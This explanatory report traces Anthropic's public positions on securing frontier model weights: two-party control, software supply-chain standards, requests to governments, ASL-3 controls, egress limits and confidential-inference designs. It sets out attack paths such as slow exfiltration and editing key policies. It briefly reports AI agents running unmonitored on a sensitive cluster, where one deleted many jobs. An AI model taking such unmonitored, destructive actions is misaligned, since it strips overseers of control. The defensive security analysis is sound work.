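# Anthropic's Public Positions on Frontier Model Security and Protecting Model Weights

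## What did Anthropic recommend in 2023, and why?

Frontier model security is the protection of the most capable AI models against theft, copying and tampering. In *Frontier Model Security*, a post published on July 25, 2023, Anthropic argued that because future models could upend economies and national security, the models and the research behind them need far stronger protection than other commercial technology gets.

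Most of the worry concerns a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, which together hold nearly everything it can do. Someone who copies the weights avoids the cost of training and pays only to run the model. The research organization RAND (2024) cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, whereas running a trained model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

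A thief also escapes the developer's safeguards. When people use Claude through Anthropic's own service, the company can filter their requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. It can't do any of this with a copy on someone else's computers. The stolen model would still have been trained to refuse dangerous requests, but whoever holds the weights can train it to stop refusing. RAND concluded that a thief needs only computing power and knowledge of the model's architecture to use the weights, and may be able to work out the architecture from the weights. The developer can't take a stolen copy back either, as Meta had learned when the weights of its Llama model leaked in March 2023, four months before Anthropic's post.

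RAND also supplied the scale that people in the field now use to compare defenses. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 kinds of attack, including password theft, bribery and armed break-in, and defined five security levels by the strongest attacker each should withstand. SL1 should stop amateurs. SL2 should stop professional criminals who pick easy targets, and SL3 should stop organized cybercrime groups and insiders who misuse their legitimate access. SL4 should withstand the routine operations of capable states. SL5 should withstand a state that has made this particular theft a top priority, though even the 2026 *SL5 Standard for AI Security* says only that such defenses "could plausibly" hold. Anthropic's post came out before RAND's scale and so doesn't use its levels, but the "highly resourced malicious cyber actors" Anthropic had in mind belong near the top of the scale.

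Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's chief information security officer, gave the fullest account of the motive. Clinton told VentureBeat in December 2023 that protecting "that one file" took up almost half of the job, at a company of roughly 300 people. Clinton said the company cared much more about non-proliferation, meaning keeping a powerful technology away from criminals, terrorists and hostile states, than about protecting valuable intellectual property, which outsiders tended to assume was its motive. Clinton had joined in April 2023 as the company's first security chief after more than a decade at Google, according to Databricks' speaker biography, *Jason Clinton*. Anthropic published the post three months later without naming an author, but it treats the text as an official statement. *Security controls including securing model weights*, Anthropic's answer to the British government on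 the subject, refers to the post for a detailed account of the company's views and practices.

### Two-party control

Anthropic's main technical recommendation was two-party control, a rule that nobody can reach a sensitive system alone. As Anthropic described it, the arrangement works like this:

1. An engineer starts with no standing access to the systems that matter.
2. To get in, the engineer files a request that gives a business reason.
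3. A coworker reads the request and approves or refuses it.
4. Approved access lasts for a limited time. When it lapses, the engineer has to ask again.

Two-party control is an old idea. Some bank vaults open only when two people turn two keys, and manufacturers, food producers and finance departments have their own versions. Anthropic recommended it for every system involved in developing, training, hosting and deploying a frontier model. It said that major technology companies already use it to defend against their most advanced attackers, and that small AI labs can afford it too, but gave no figures for either claim.

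Under ordinary standing access, an attacker who tricks an engineer into giving up a login gets everything the engineer can reach, possibly including the weights. Under two-party control, the login alone isn't enough to reach the weights. The attacker must also file a request in the engineer's name, invent a plausible reason and hope the coworker reviewing it doesn't check with the engineer. If the coworker approves the request, the attacker gets a few hours rather than months of unnoticed access. The attacker might instead wait until the engineer has an approved session open and use that.

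Some invented numbers give a feel for how much this buys. Say that 100 employees can reach the weights, and that each has a 1 percent chance per year of losing a login to an attacker, independently of the others. With standing access, the chance that the attacker gets in during a given year is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. If the attacker needs two of those logins, one to ask and one to approve, the chance falls to about 26 percent. That is better, but nobody would call it safe. Cut the group to ten people and the two figures become 9.6 percent and 0.4 percent. So the rule does far more good when few people are eligible to ask and approve. (Even these figures flatter it. An attacker who has fooled one engineer will try the same trick on the rest, and an honest coworker may approve a bad request.)

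Two colluding employees can defeat the rule, because one can make the request and the other can approve it. The remaining protections are the time limit, a record of both names if the company keeps one they can't edit, and any separate controls on data leaving the building. A company could require a third person's approval or choose the approver at random. Anthropic proposed neither in 2023, although its name for the design, "multi-party authorization," allows for more than two people.

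Collusion between two employees would be a lot of trouble for a criminal gang to arrange, but recruiting a second employee is ordinary work for an intelligence service. RAND lists bribery, extortion and planting job candidates among the ways to steal weights. Its experts disagreed about many threats but broadly agreed that insiders are a serious one. RAND also lists attacks that bypass the main access controls, such as finding a forgotten, less secure copy of the data. Anthropic acknowledged that two-party control isn't enough by itself when it wrote that the control depends on "the gamut of cybersecurity best practices" to work.

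Two-party authorization also takes more time, since every request occupies two people. Anthropic conceded that security can slow research down and said there are "creative ways" to limit the damage, but described none. It was still putting the controls in place when it published the post; by May 2025 it was listing two-party authorization among its protections.

### Software standards and the chain of custody

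An approval system does little good if someone inserts malicious code into the software that approved people run. To guard against this, Anthropic recommended two existing frameworks, which it called the gold standard.

The Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is a catalog of good practices for any organization that writes software, such as guarding source code against unauthorized changes, reviewing and testing it, and fixing flaws found after release. Supply Chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is narrower. Under SLSA, the system that builds a program issues a signed record of what went into it and how the build ran, so that whoever receives the program can check where it came from.

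Anthropic said that the two together give every deployed AI system a "chain of custody," meaning that one can trace a deployed model back to the company that developed it. For example, when training ends, the developer's system might compute a hash of the weights, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one number in the file. It would then sign a record that ties the hash to the training code and the company. Later, the server that loads the model would compute the hash again and reject any file that doesn't match a signed record, including altered weights swapped in by a saboteur.

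This protects the model's integrity rather than its secrecy. A thief who copies the weights will run them on a machine that skips the check. The fingerprint could identify a stolen copy only if the thief had not changed any of the weights. The frameworks do help against theft indirectly, because compromised machine-learning software is one way attackers reach weights, according to RAND. Two-party control is the Anthropic recommendation aimed directly at theft.

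### What Anthropic asked of governments, and what came of it

Anthropic expected many of these measures to begin as voluntary arrangements, and wrote that governments might later use their purchasing or regulatory powers to make them compulsory. It made three concrete requests, which have had very different outcomes.

Anthropic's most modest recommendation was that NIST extend the SSDF to cover model development. Anthropic had asserted that producing and deploying a model is "almost identical" to producing and deploying software. NIST extended the framework a year later with Booth, Souppaya and colleagues' *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), a supplement for companies that produce AI models, companies that build them into products, and buyers. Anthropic can claim little of the credit, since President Biden had assigned NIST the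 task in an October 2023 executive order. NIST also found AI-specific practices to add, which suggests that "almost identical" was a slight overstatement.

Anthropic's procurement request aimed to reach frontier labs through their suppliers. The labs mostly run their models on computers owned by large American cloud companies, which want federal contracts. The government could write security practices into those contracts without waiting for Congress to pass anything. As a precedent, Anthropic cited a 2021 executive order that had led the White House budget office to set security rules for software that agencies buy, and said the industry had "invested heavily" to comply.

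That precedent was less solid than it sounded, because nobody had yet signed the final version of the form on which vendors would attest to their security practices when Anthropic declared the policy a success. The budget office issued its rule in September 2022, but the White House didn't approve the form until March 2024, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements*. Companies may well have spent money in anticipation, though.

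The Trump administration first dropped a plan to write the form into the federal procurement regulations, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026). Then, on January 23, 2026, budget director Vought rescinded the requirement itself. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), he called it "unproven and burdensome" and said it had rewarded compliance over real investment in security. Agencies may still ask for the form and consult the SSDF, but they no longer have to. Not everyone in the industry had wanted relief from the requirement. In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, Lipner wrote for the software industry group SAFECode that its members' main complaint was that the form covered only part of the SSDF, and that any company with a mature security program would have little trouble meeting it.

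Had the rule survived, the cloud route would probably have worked only in part, because a rule about how a cloud company develops its software does little to limit who inside the lab can access the weights. To limit that access, the government would have to require two-party control in its contracts with the labs themselves. Anthropic proposed this, but the attestation episode did not test it.

Anthropic's third request was that frontier AI be treated like critical infrastructure. The United States recognizes 16 critical infrastructure sectors, including financial services, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) oversees the partnerships between government and industry in them. These partnerships include confidential discussions and centers that collect and share information about threats, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure*.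 Anthropic suggested making frontier AI a sub-sector of the existing information technology sector. Membership could help if a foreign intelligence service probed one lab's network, because the other labs would want to know that day and the government may know things about the intruder that no lab does.

The US government had still not made the designation in August 2026, when Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone* (2026) urged the President to do so. The advocacy group counts model weights as part of the sector and argues that AI passes the test CISA uses: it is a coherent sector, its failure would be crippling, existing oversight doesn't cover the risks, and coordination would help. In GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*, however, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, said that the things AI runs on, such as data centers and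 communications networks, are probably critical, while AI itself is derived from them. On that view, a data center might qualify for help, but not the model weights stored in it.

Former officials expect some kind of designation eventually. It would bring incident response, security software and real-time intelligence, often free of charge, according to CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*. In the same article, Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary of homeland security, predicted that agencies would fight over which of them should take the lead. Hayden also pointed to a faster route through ANCHOR-CI, a program that the Department of Homeland Security launched in July 2026. It lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors, which comes close to what Anthropic wanted in 2023. It is unclear whether CISA has the standing to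 use the program for AI labs. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reported in November that the agency was missing from public discussions of the President's new AI task force.

The designation may offer only limited protection. RAND noted that, by the US government's assessment, several foreign agencies can already penetrate various kinds of American critical infrastructure. It concluded that the requirements and resources attached to the status don't reliably keep foreign states out. Anthropic's argument for the designation is therefore best read as an argument for sharing information. Other channels for that have begun to open. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) explains that a June 2026 executive order told agencies to design a voluntary framework for developers to engage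 with the government before releasing a model. In July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that, according to S&P Global (2026), will use models such as Anthropic's Mythos to find software flaws and warn defenders across government and industry. However, Gold Eagle mostly enlists the labs to help others, rather than providing the help Anthropic had requested in guarding the labs.

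By June 2026, Anthropic was asking for binding law. Its policy framework from that month (Anthropic, 2026) would require large developers to report any theft or malicious alteration of a covered model's weights to a government agency within 15 days of discovering it or having good reason to believe it had happened. Developers that failed to report could face civil penalties that grow with their revenue. They would have to run a security program that can withstand both outsiders and insiders, describe it publicly in general terms, and give the agency the details on request. They would also regularly hire people to try to break in, and tell the agency what kinds of weaknesses these testers found and how far the repairs had progressed. A legal safe harbor would let developers share threat intelligence with one another and with the government. This keeps the substance of the 2023 request but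 drops the critical-infrastructure label.

The proposed law would cover Anthropic and other companies that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The text no longer mentions two-party control, the SSDF or SLSA. It instead requires security to be "scaled to the consequences of compromise," without specifying a RAND level or other measure. A flexible standard stays useful longer than a list of controls, but it leaves the developer and an agency that doesn't exist yet to decide how much security is enough for a given model.

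### Early reactions

Early readers of Anthropic's post were friendly but wanted more. On a forum copy, one commenter was happy to see the company take security seriously but "a little sad about the paucity of details" on public-private cooperation. The complaint was fair, because that part of the post is only three sentences long and Anthropic didn't say which agency should take charge or what the labs would share. Another comment listed measures the post had left out, including background checks, outside audits, penetration tests and a policy on disclosing breaches. The 2026 framework addressed the last two.

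Advocates of open models had a more basic objection, that guarding weights was futile or even harmful. Companies such as Meta and Mistral publish the weights of some of their models for anyone to download, and VentureBeat's December 2023 article quoted several people who held this view. William Falcon, chief executive of Lightning AI, said that it was "too late" because people know how to train models, capable weights are free online, and the open-source community is catching up fast. Nicolas Patry, an engineer at Hugging Face, which hosts open models, argued that openness usually improves security because anyone can look for flaws, while a system that depends on secrecy is fragile. Rishi Bommasani, Percy Liang and others argued more carefully in a Stanford policy brief that open models spread power and allow scrutiny, and that the question is how much risk they add beyond closed models and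 older technologies. They described the evidence for such added risk as "quite limited."

Patry's argument is strong when the secret is a design. Engineers have long held that a good lock should stay secure even when everybody knows how it works. But weights are more like the contents of the safe than the design of the lock, and Anthropic could publish exactly how its two-party control works without revealing any weights. In the same article, Heather Frase of Georgetown University raised the further difficulty that failures in ordinary open-source software mostly hurt the people who chose to install it, whereas a misused model hurts people who never used it, such as the victims of deepfake scams.

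Clinton largely conceded the objectors' point. Today's open models "do not pose the biggest risks that we're concerned about," Clinton said, so governments should start by regulating frontier models. RAND's Sella Nevo also wasn't worried about the models of 2023, but thought it "eminently plausible" that models would matter for national security within two years. Later developments support that forecast. In April 2026 Anthropic said that its Mythos model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities. A year earlier, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, AI models had been finding them in single and double digits. Anyone who stole Mythos's weights would have a powerful hacking tool and could use it without being monitored.

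A weaker version of Falcon's point still holds. If open models reach the same ability a few months later, guarding the weights only keeps that ability from attackers for those months. That time may still be very valuable, since defenders can use it to patch the flaws the model has found. How much to spend on protection depends on how long the lead lasts and what an attacker could do in that time. Anthropic's 2023 post gave no estimate of either.

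## Which protections does Anthropic say it has built since?

Two months after the 2023 post, in September, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on catastrophic risk and began tying the strength of its security to what its models can do. Version 2, from October 2024, required stronger protection for any model that crossed a set threshold for dangerous abilities. One threshold covered models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

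For the weights of such a model, the policy required the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Security Standard, under which Anthropic had to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights." Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reprints the Standard, which covers hacktivists, criminal hackers, organized cybercrime, terrorist groups, corporate spies, employees, and state programs that attack widely without singling out Anthropic. It excludes state programs that specifically target Anthropic and roughly ten non-state groups with state-level resources and the ability to exploit software flaws nobody else knows about. In May 2025 Anthropic also excluded sophisticated insiders.

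So the Standard leaves out many of the "highly resourced malicious cyber actors" that worried Anthropic in 2023. Anthropic's stated reason was that testing should confirm that the model wouldn't meaningfully increase these groups' ability to do harm. That is plausible, since a state with its own weapons laboratories gains little from a model that helps beginners. But a state that steals the weights might pass them on or lose them to someone who would gain a lot.

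### The October 2024 plans

Alongside version 2, Anthropic published 17 security measures that it planned as part of ASL-3. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) describes these plans as non-binding and notes that many of the measures were already in place. It does not mark which ones, so it is hard to tell from the list how much was new.

Several items applied the 2023 recommendations. Anthropic planned to require two-party control and a hardware key check for access to the weights. It would also use SLSA to improve its controls on building and deploying software, and give researchers tools that let them work without direct access to the weights. Other items went beyond the 2023 post, such as sweeping offices for hidden surveillance devices.

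Anthropic also planned to plant fake model weights on its systems. A decoy file looks like the real thing, and opening it alerts the security team. Because nobody has a legitimate reason to open the file, the alert is very unlikely to be false. A decoy can also show how an intruder works, but it doesn't help against a thief who knows where the real file is. By May 2025 Anthropic was reporting that it used "honeypots," the general term for such traps, but it didn't mention fake weights.

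### What Anthropic said it had built by May 2025

Anthropic put the Standard into effect in May 2025 with the launch of Claude Opus 4. It hadn't established that the model needed this level of protection, but it couldn't rule that out and chose to act early. Its account of the work begins with six routes to the weights:

1. Compromising employees' laptops and phones.
2. Tampering with software or tools that Anthropic gets from others.
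3. Physical attacks, including coercing staff.
4. Breaking into servers and services in the cloud.
5. Turning limited access into wider access.
6. Getting the data out.

The first four are ways to get in, the fifth is how an intruder moves toward the weights, and the sixth is the theft. Anthropic said it had added more than 100 new controls against these routes. It described four in some detail and summarized others in a few words each, saying that security professionals already know them.

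Two-party control was one of the four, and Anthropic referred readers to the 2023 post for the reasoning. As planned in 2024, an employee who asks for timed access to the weights must also log in with a physical security key. This makes the first step of an attack harder, because the key won't work on a fake login page and tricking an engineer out of a password is no longer enough. However, the 2025 claim covers only access to the weights, which is the most important part but much less than the 2023 post had recommended.

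Anthropic introduced binary allowlisting on staff devices, so only software on an approved list will run. Together with monitoring software, it blocks what Anthropic called "less sophisticated malware." An attacker who takes over an approved program may still get through.

Anthropic required every change to sensitive code to carry a cryptographic signature, made particular teams responsible for critical parts, and added extra reviews for some changes. It had Claude help review routine changes, such as minor updates to code that a person had already approved, so that these controls wouldn't slow engineers down. This is one example of the "creative ways" to limit the burden of security that Anthropic had mentioned in 2023.

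Anthropic also said that it used SLSA in its build pipeline and that its program incorporated standards from the SSDF. Both claims are vague. SLSA, for example, has levels of increasing strictness, and Anthropic didn't say which it had reached.

The Standard set an expectation that 5 to 10 percent of employees would work on security. Anthropic reported 5.2 percent in "security and security-adjacent roles" and counted the commitment as fulfilled. At a company of 1,000 people, that would be 52 employees, and reclassifying three of them would put the company below 5 percent. The result therefore depends heavily on which roles count as security-adjacent, which Anthropic didn't define.

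Anthropic cited four certifications that required audits: SOC 2 Type 2, CSA STAR Level 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001. These show that outsiders have examined how the company generally manages security, cloud services and AI, but they don't test whether a skilled thief could get the weights. More relevantly, Anthropic said that outside auditors had reviewed its initial design for the ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements, but it didn't name the auditors or describe their suggestions. A design audit also doesn't establish whether the controls work in practice. Anthropic said it would keep having outsiders review whether they do, and that it hired people to attack its systems.

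Anthropic acknowledged that the work was unfinished. Its next steps included "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls," so some people or systems evidently had a way around them. The weights are also on partners' systems, because customers can use Claude through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic said these partners must have equivalent controls, but cited no audit of whether they do.

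### Limiting how fast data can leave

Egress bandwidth control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Anthropic considered it the most unusual of its controls and called it experimental. It wasn't in the 2023 post or the 2024 plans. It relies on the weights being far larger than the text that makes up most of what a language model sends to its users.

If the weights took up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, an intruder could copy them out over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection in 8,000 seconds, about 2.2 hours. With a limit of 10 megabits per second, the same theft would take 800,000 seconds, about 9.3 days, so the security team would have more than a week to notice the steady flow of data. Anthropic has since described its weights as "multi-terabyte," and three terabytes would take about four weeks at that limit.

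But the limit has to leave enough bandwidth for customers' answers. A service that sends out a million tokens per second at four bytes each, for example, needs 32 megabits per second for those tokens alone, enough to carry a terabyte in under three days. An intruder who disguised the weights as ordinary answers could use that capacity, so the limit works only if the company can also tell normal traffic from abnormal.

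A patient thief could also stay well below the limit. At 1 megabit per second, the terabyte takes about three months, but the stream is much harder to spot. The thief could also shrink the file first. Storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the size by three quarters, though it usually reduces the model's quality somewhat. A bandwidth limit does not stop someone who walks out with the drives or has the authority to raise the limit. It also does not protect secrets that are small to begin with, such as a training method that fits on a page.

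In May 2025 Anthropic called its limit on outbound data "preliminary" and gave no figure for it. It expected the limit to become low enough over time to make undetected theft very difficult, even for an attacker deep inside its systems. As a side benefit, setting limits had already forced Anthropic to work out where data was leaving its systems and why.

### The 2026 Risk Reports

Since the RSP's 2026 rewrite, Anthropic has published periodic assessments of the dangers its models pose. The first, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out in February and lists ten notable controls on weights, including two-party control and egress limits. It also gives details missing from the 2025 account. Privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour. Technical rules stop anyone from saving weights to storage outside the company's perimeter. Sensitive systems reject requests from unapproved network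 locations even when the credentials are valid, so a stolen login alone isn't enough to gain access.

The Standard left out targeted state attacks on the grounds that the states behind them would gain little from the model. In February 2026 Anthropic instead wrote that stopping such attacks "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved." The second explanation is much more worrying because it applies however useful the model is to the thief.

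In April, Anthropic listed the ten controls again in its risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had found to be very good at discovering software flaws. It added that the model itself occasionally gets fairly sensitive internal access, which raises the risk of exposing data. Neither the 2023 post nor the ASL-3 list of attackers had treated a model as a possible insider.

The second Risk Report, from August 2026, has an appendix on weight security. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it again lists ten controls, but Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them and didn't identify which six. Anthropic acknowledged that it can't stop the most capable states and said that no other frontier developer can either. It expects the problem to get worse because new computing capacity is coming online at providers whose security varies, and attackers are benefiting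 from better models faster than defenses mature. Every safeguard that makes Claude harder to misuse through normal channels also makes stealing the weights more attractive by comparison.

Two incidents in the August report suggest that Anthropic's monitoring had gaps, although neither involved stolen weights. Contractors at data-labeling companies used a flaw in a platform to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview for about two weeks. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and then contained it within 90 minutes. In the other incident, ai.rud.is reports, AI agents were running unmonitored on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic found out only because one of them deleted many jobs. It has since added controls that would probably have blocked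 the agents, but its monitoring still doesn't cover all use of sensitive clusters.

The RSP now lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, request an outside review of a Risk Report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) pointed out that the Trust hadn't requested one for the August edition and recommended that it do so next time.

### The Roadmap and its revisions

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals with target dates, describes what the company still plans to build. The first version, from February 2026, proposed "moonshot" security projects for a time when the world's best-resourced attackers might target the company. By April, Anthropic had chosen two. One was a small mock-up of its research environment under extreme security, with equally strict physical protection and networks cut off from the outside except for a few restricted connections.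 The other was a way to verify which model had produced a given output.

On May 5, ten days before the first phase of the mock-up was due, Anthropic moved the deadline to September 30 so that it could first put the people and resources into more ordinary improvements. It also wrote that, after early discussions, it was "skeptical that isolated networks are a feasible path forward" within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. A year earlier, it had presented egress limits as a step toward such networks.

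Anthropic (2026) sounded more hopeful on October 19, when it reported that it had built prototype isolated environments and run workloads in them to measure how much isolation reduced productivity. It didn't publish the results. It had also listed the controls it would need and begun putting them into production. It planned to run inference (answering requests) in isolated environments "in the near future." This plan is narrower than isolating the whole research operation, where staff constantly move code and data. Anthropic judged that it had "broadly achieved" the substance of the goal, but it had put little work into the matching physical controls, which were part of the goal as written. With the project off the list, the plan for isolated inference has no public deadline.

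The main remaining security goal is "leveling up across the board." Anthropic has a list of improvements to harden its systems against theft and tampering, and aims to complete "a strong majority" of them by July 1, 2027. The May version of the Roadmap gave the same target date and said that Anthropic (2026) had just shifted resources to speed up this work. In October, Anthropic added goals for the physical security of data centers and for platform security. It said that both matter more now that it is building its own data centers and running more "bare-metal" deployments, which run directly on physical servers without a cloud company's software layer.

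Anthropic also aims, by January 1, 2027, to keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for suspicious behavior by human and AI insiders. That would address the kind of gap the deleted jobs exposed.

The timing of the July goal is awkward because, in the same Roadmap, Anthropic calls it plausible that its AI systems could fully automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. Anthropic expects to have met most of its goals by then, but the ones it names don't include the broad hardening of its systems. It also says it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers." As of late November 2026, the latest entries in the Roadmap's change log were dated October 19.

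### Inference verification

The second moonshot, which Anthropic first called "provable inference" and now calls "inference verification," deals with sabotage. An attacker who got into Anthropic's systems might alter the weights in place or swap in another model that serves the attacker's purposes. The signed records that Anthropic recommended in 2023 can catch a bad file when a server loads it. Inference verification checks the model's output to establish that a specific set of weights produced it. One way to do this is to rerun a sample of requests on a trusted copy of the model and compare the answers.

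Anthropic reports in *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of completed and revised Roadmap goals, that it has a prototype running on its production systems. While building it, the company began signing all of its internal token traffic, which caught one very rare, harmless glitch. Anthropic changed the name because a strict proof is only one of several ways to gain high confidence in the outputs.

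None of this hides the weights, and a thief with a copy can run it elsewhere without the checks. The technique might make theft somewhat harder if it can show that outgoing text is what the model would really have written, because an intruder would then have less room to smuggle weights out in fake answers. But Anthropic's stated aim is integrity. Its February list of possible moonshots also included studying how to use confidential computing, in which hardware hides data even from the machine's owner, at every stage of a model's development, but this was not one of the two projects Anthropic chose.

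## How could a model run on a machine whose owner cannot read its weights?

Anthropic had been working on confidential computing before it put the subject on that list. *Confidential Inference Systems*, a June 2025 whitepaper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, describes how to run a model this way. Pattern Labs is a security company, since renamed Irregular, whose chief executive, Dan Lahav, also co-wrote the RAND report. Anthropic announced the paper on a companion page, *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*.

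Encryption ordinarily protects files on a disk and data crossing a network, but not data that a computer is using, because a chip has to read numbers to multiply them. To answer a request, the computer needs the weights, the request and the answer unencrypted. Whoever controls a computer can normally read its memory, so a lab that rents servers exposes its weights to the cloud company and to anyone who breaks into that company's systems. Homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data that stays encrypted, would avoid this, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature for the scale and speed that AI inference needs.

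The proposed solution relies on trusted execution environments (TEEs), parts of a computer that hardware isolates from everything else running on it. Even the operating system can't read a TEE's memory, and debugging tools can't pause or inspect a program running inside it. The hardware can also sign an attestation, a statement of exactly which code the TEE is running.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that an attacker controls everything outside the TEE, including the rest of the machine, the network and the storage. They also assume that the model's owner, the user and the cloud provider each regard the other two as potential attackers. They therefore treat the provider as a potential threat to the weights, an assumption critics later used against Anthropic.

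A TEE can hide the weights, the user's data or both, and each goal needs its own design. According to *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026), Cohere, a Canadian AI company, sells a privacy service that hides customers' prompts from the cloud provider and from Cohere itself. A system that hides only the weights might let the cloud provider read every conversation, because the provider decrypts each request before passing it into the TEE. To keep requests private as well, the user's device has to check the attestation and encrypt the request so that only the TEE can open it.

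Hiding the weights would let a developer run its model in someone else's cloud, or in a customer's own building, without giving the machine's owner access to them. For models that need RAND's SL4 or higher, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that a developer might also hide the weights from its own staff, starting when training begins.

### Releasing the key

The central step is getting the decryption key into the TEE without giving it to anyone else. In the whitepaper's design, this works as follows:

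1. The developer encrypts the weights and puts them in ordinary cloud storage. The key stays in a key management system (KMS), a service that holds keys and decides who may use them.
2. The host machine starts the TEE and copies the encrypted weights into it.
3. The TEE creates a temporary pair of keys. Anyone can lock a message with the public key, but only the private key, which never leaves the TEE, can unlock it.
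4. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the code in the TEE and signs an attestation that contains both the fingerprint and the public key. The TEE sends this to the KMS.
5. The KMS checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with those of approved code. If everything matches, it locks the decryption key with the public key and sends it back.
6. The TEE unlocks the decryption key, decrypts the weights and starts answering requests.

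The TEE has no direct network connection, so all of these messages pass through the host, which the developer doesn't trust. The attestation's signature covers the TEE's public key, so the host can't replace that key without invalidating the signature. Otherwise, the host could send its own public key to the KMS and receive a decryption key that it could open. The host can still block the messages, which would stop the service but wouldn't reveal the weights.

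The KMS commonly holds a master key that never leaves it. The weights are stored encrypted with a second key, which is stored encrypted with the master key. The TEE sends the encrypted second key to the KMS, which decrypts it with the master key, re-encrypts it with the temporary public key and sends it back. The KMS handles only the second key, which may be just 32 bytes long, and never the terabytes of weights.

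### Including the AI chips

Large models run on AI chips, which are separate from a server's main processor. A TEE on the main processor alone gives the weights little protection, because they have to leave it to reach the AI chip.

Some chips, such as Nvidia's H100, have built-in protection. They receive encrypted weights, decrypt them inside their own private memory, turn off their debugging features and sign an attestation. In the simpler arrangement, the main processor only passes along data it can't read. In the other, a trusted execution environment (TEE) on the main processor decrypts the weights, encrypts them again for the chip and sends them across, so the developer has to trust both that TEE and the chip's.

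If a chip has no such protection, engineers can build a bridge to it from the main processor's TEE. They might use hardware rules that allow only the TEE to communicate with the chip, or they might treat an entire virtual machine, including the chip, as the TEE. The second option is simpler but puts a whole operating system, with all its flaws, inside the protected area. With either kind of bridge, the weights travel from processor to chip unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic concede that the approach is "not airtight." Whether a chip has its own protection matters to Anthropic because it uses chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, whose support for confidential computing is uneven, according to elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*.

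The whitepaper treats the AI chip as a single device and leaves out the connections between chips. That is a large omission for a frontier model, because the model's data moves between many chips throughout the computation. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so even a one-terabyte model needs at least 13 of them.

Speed is probably a smaller problem. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a prototype chat service on an H100 in which the protection increased the delay by less than 1 percent for large models and long inputs. But the prototype hid users' messages rather than the weights, and a model spread over many chips may slow down more.

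### Where to keep the key

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for the KMS. The easiest is the cloud company's own key service, in the developer's account. Such services can often check attestations already, so the developer can write a policy that allows only the approved TEE to decrypt.

In the whitepaper's example of how this can fail, an attacker hijacks the administrator account that a developer uses on Amazon's cloud. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in storage, looks up which key protects them, and edits the key's policy to add their own account to those allowed to decrypt. The attacker then decrypts the weights without having to touch the TEE, which works correctly throughout.

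Anyone who can change the policy can therefore get the weights. Anthropic's 2023 advice on two-party control would imply that a second person must approve policy changes. That should stop an attacker who has hijacked one account, but it wouldn't stop the cloud company, which runs the key service and could bypass the policy.

The developer could instead run its own KMS on a machine it controls. An attacker who hijacked a cloud account could no longer rewrite the policy, but the developer would have to protect the keys, secure a connection over the internet and check attestations. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the checking is hard to get right. If the KMS accepts a bad signature, it will give the key to an impostor.

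The strictest choice is to run the KMS inside the TEE, so that the key is generated there and never leaves it. RAND's conditions for SL4 and SL5 effectively require this. The setup is awkward to build because some TEEs have no permanent storage. Engineers can work around that by keeping a TEE running continuously with the key in its encrypted memory, but a crash could then destroy the key.

Wherever the KMS is, the developer should log every use of the key. For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the KMS offline except when a server needs to load the weights.

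### Checking the code

An attestation shows which code is running, but not whether that code is safe. The program in the TEE has to be able to decrypt the weights, and the hardware won't stop it from then sending them elsewhere. The program could also leak users' conversations. All parties therefore need to be able to read its source code, whether the developer and the provider own it jointly or it is open to everyone. The developer loses little by publishing it, since the program is a general-purpose loader that contains neither the weights nor any other secrets.

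Reading the source code isn't enough either, because computers run a compiled version, and whoever compiles it can add hidden code. If Anthropic compiled the program alone, users couldn't rule out code that copied their data, and if Amazon did, Anthropic couldn't rule out code that copied its weights. An outsider who broke into the build system could also add such code without either company knowing.

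The best remedy is a reproducible build, in which the same source code always produces exactly the same file. Each party compiles the program itself and compares the result with the published version. This gives stronger assurance than the signed build records that Anthropic recommended in 2023, because anyone relying on those records still has to trust the system that built the program. If a reproducible build isn't possible, specialists can compare the compiled program with the source, or the parties can use a program that an independent group has built and checked.

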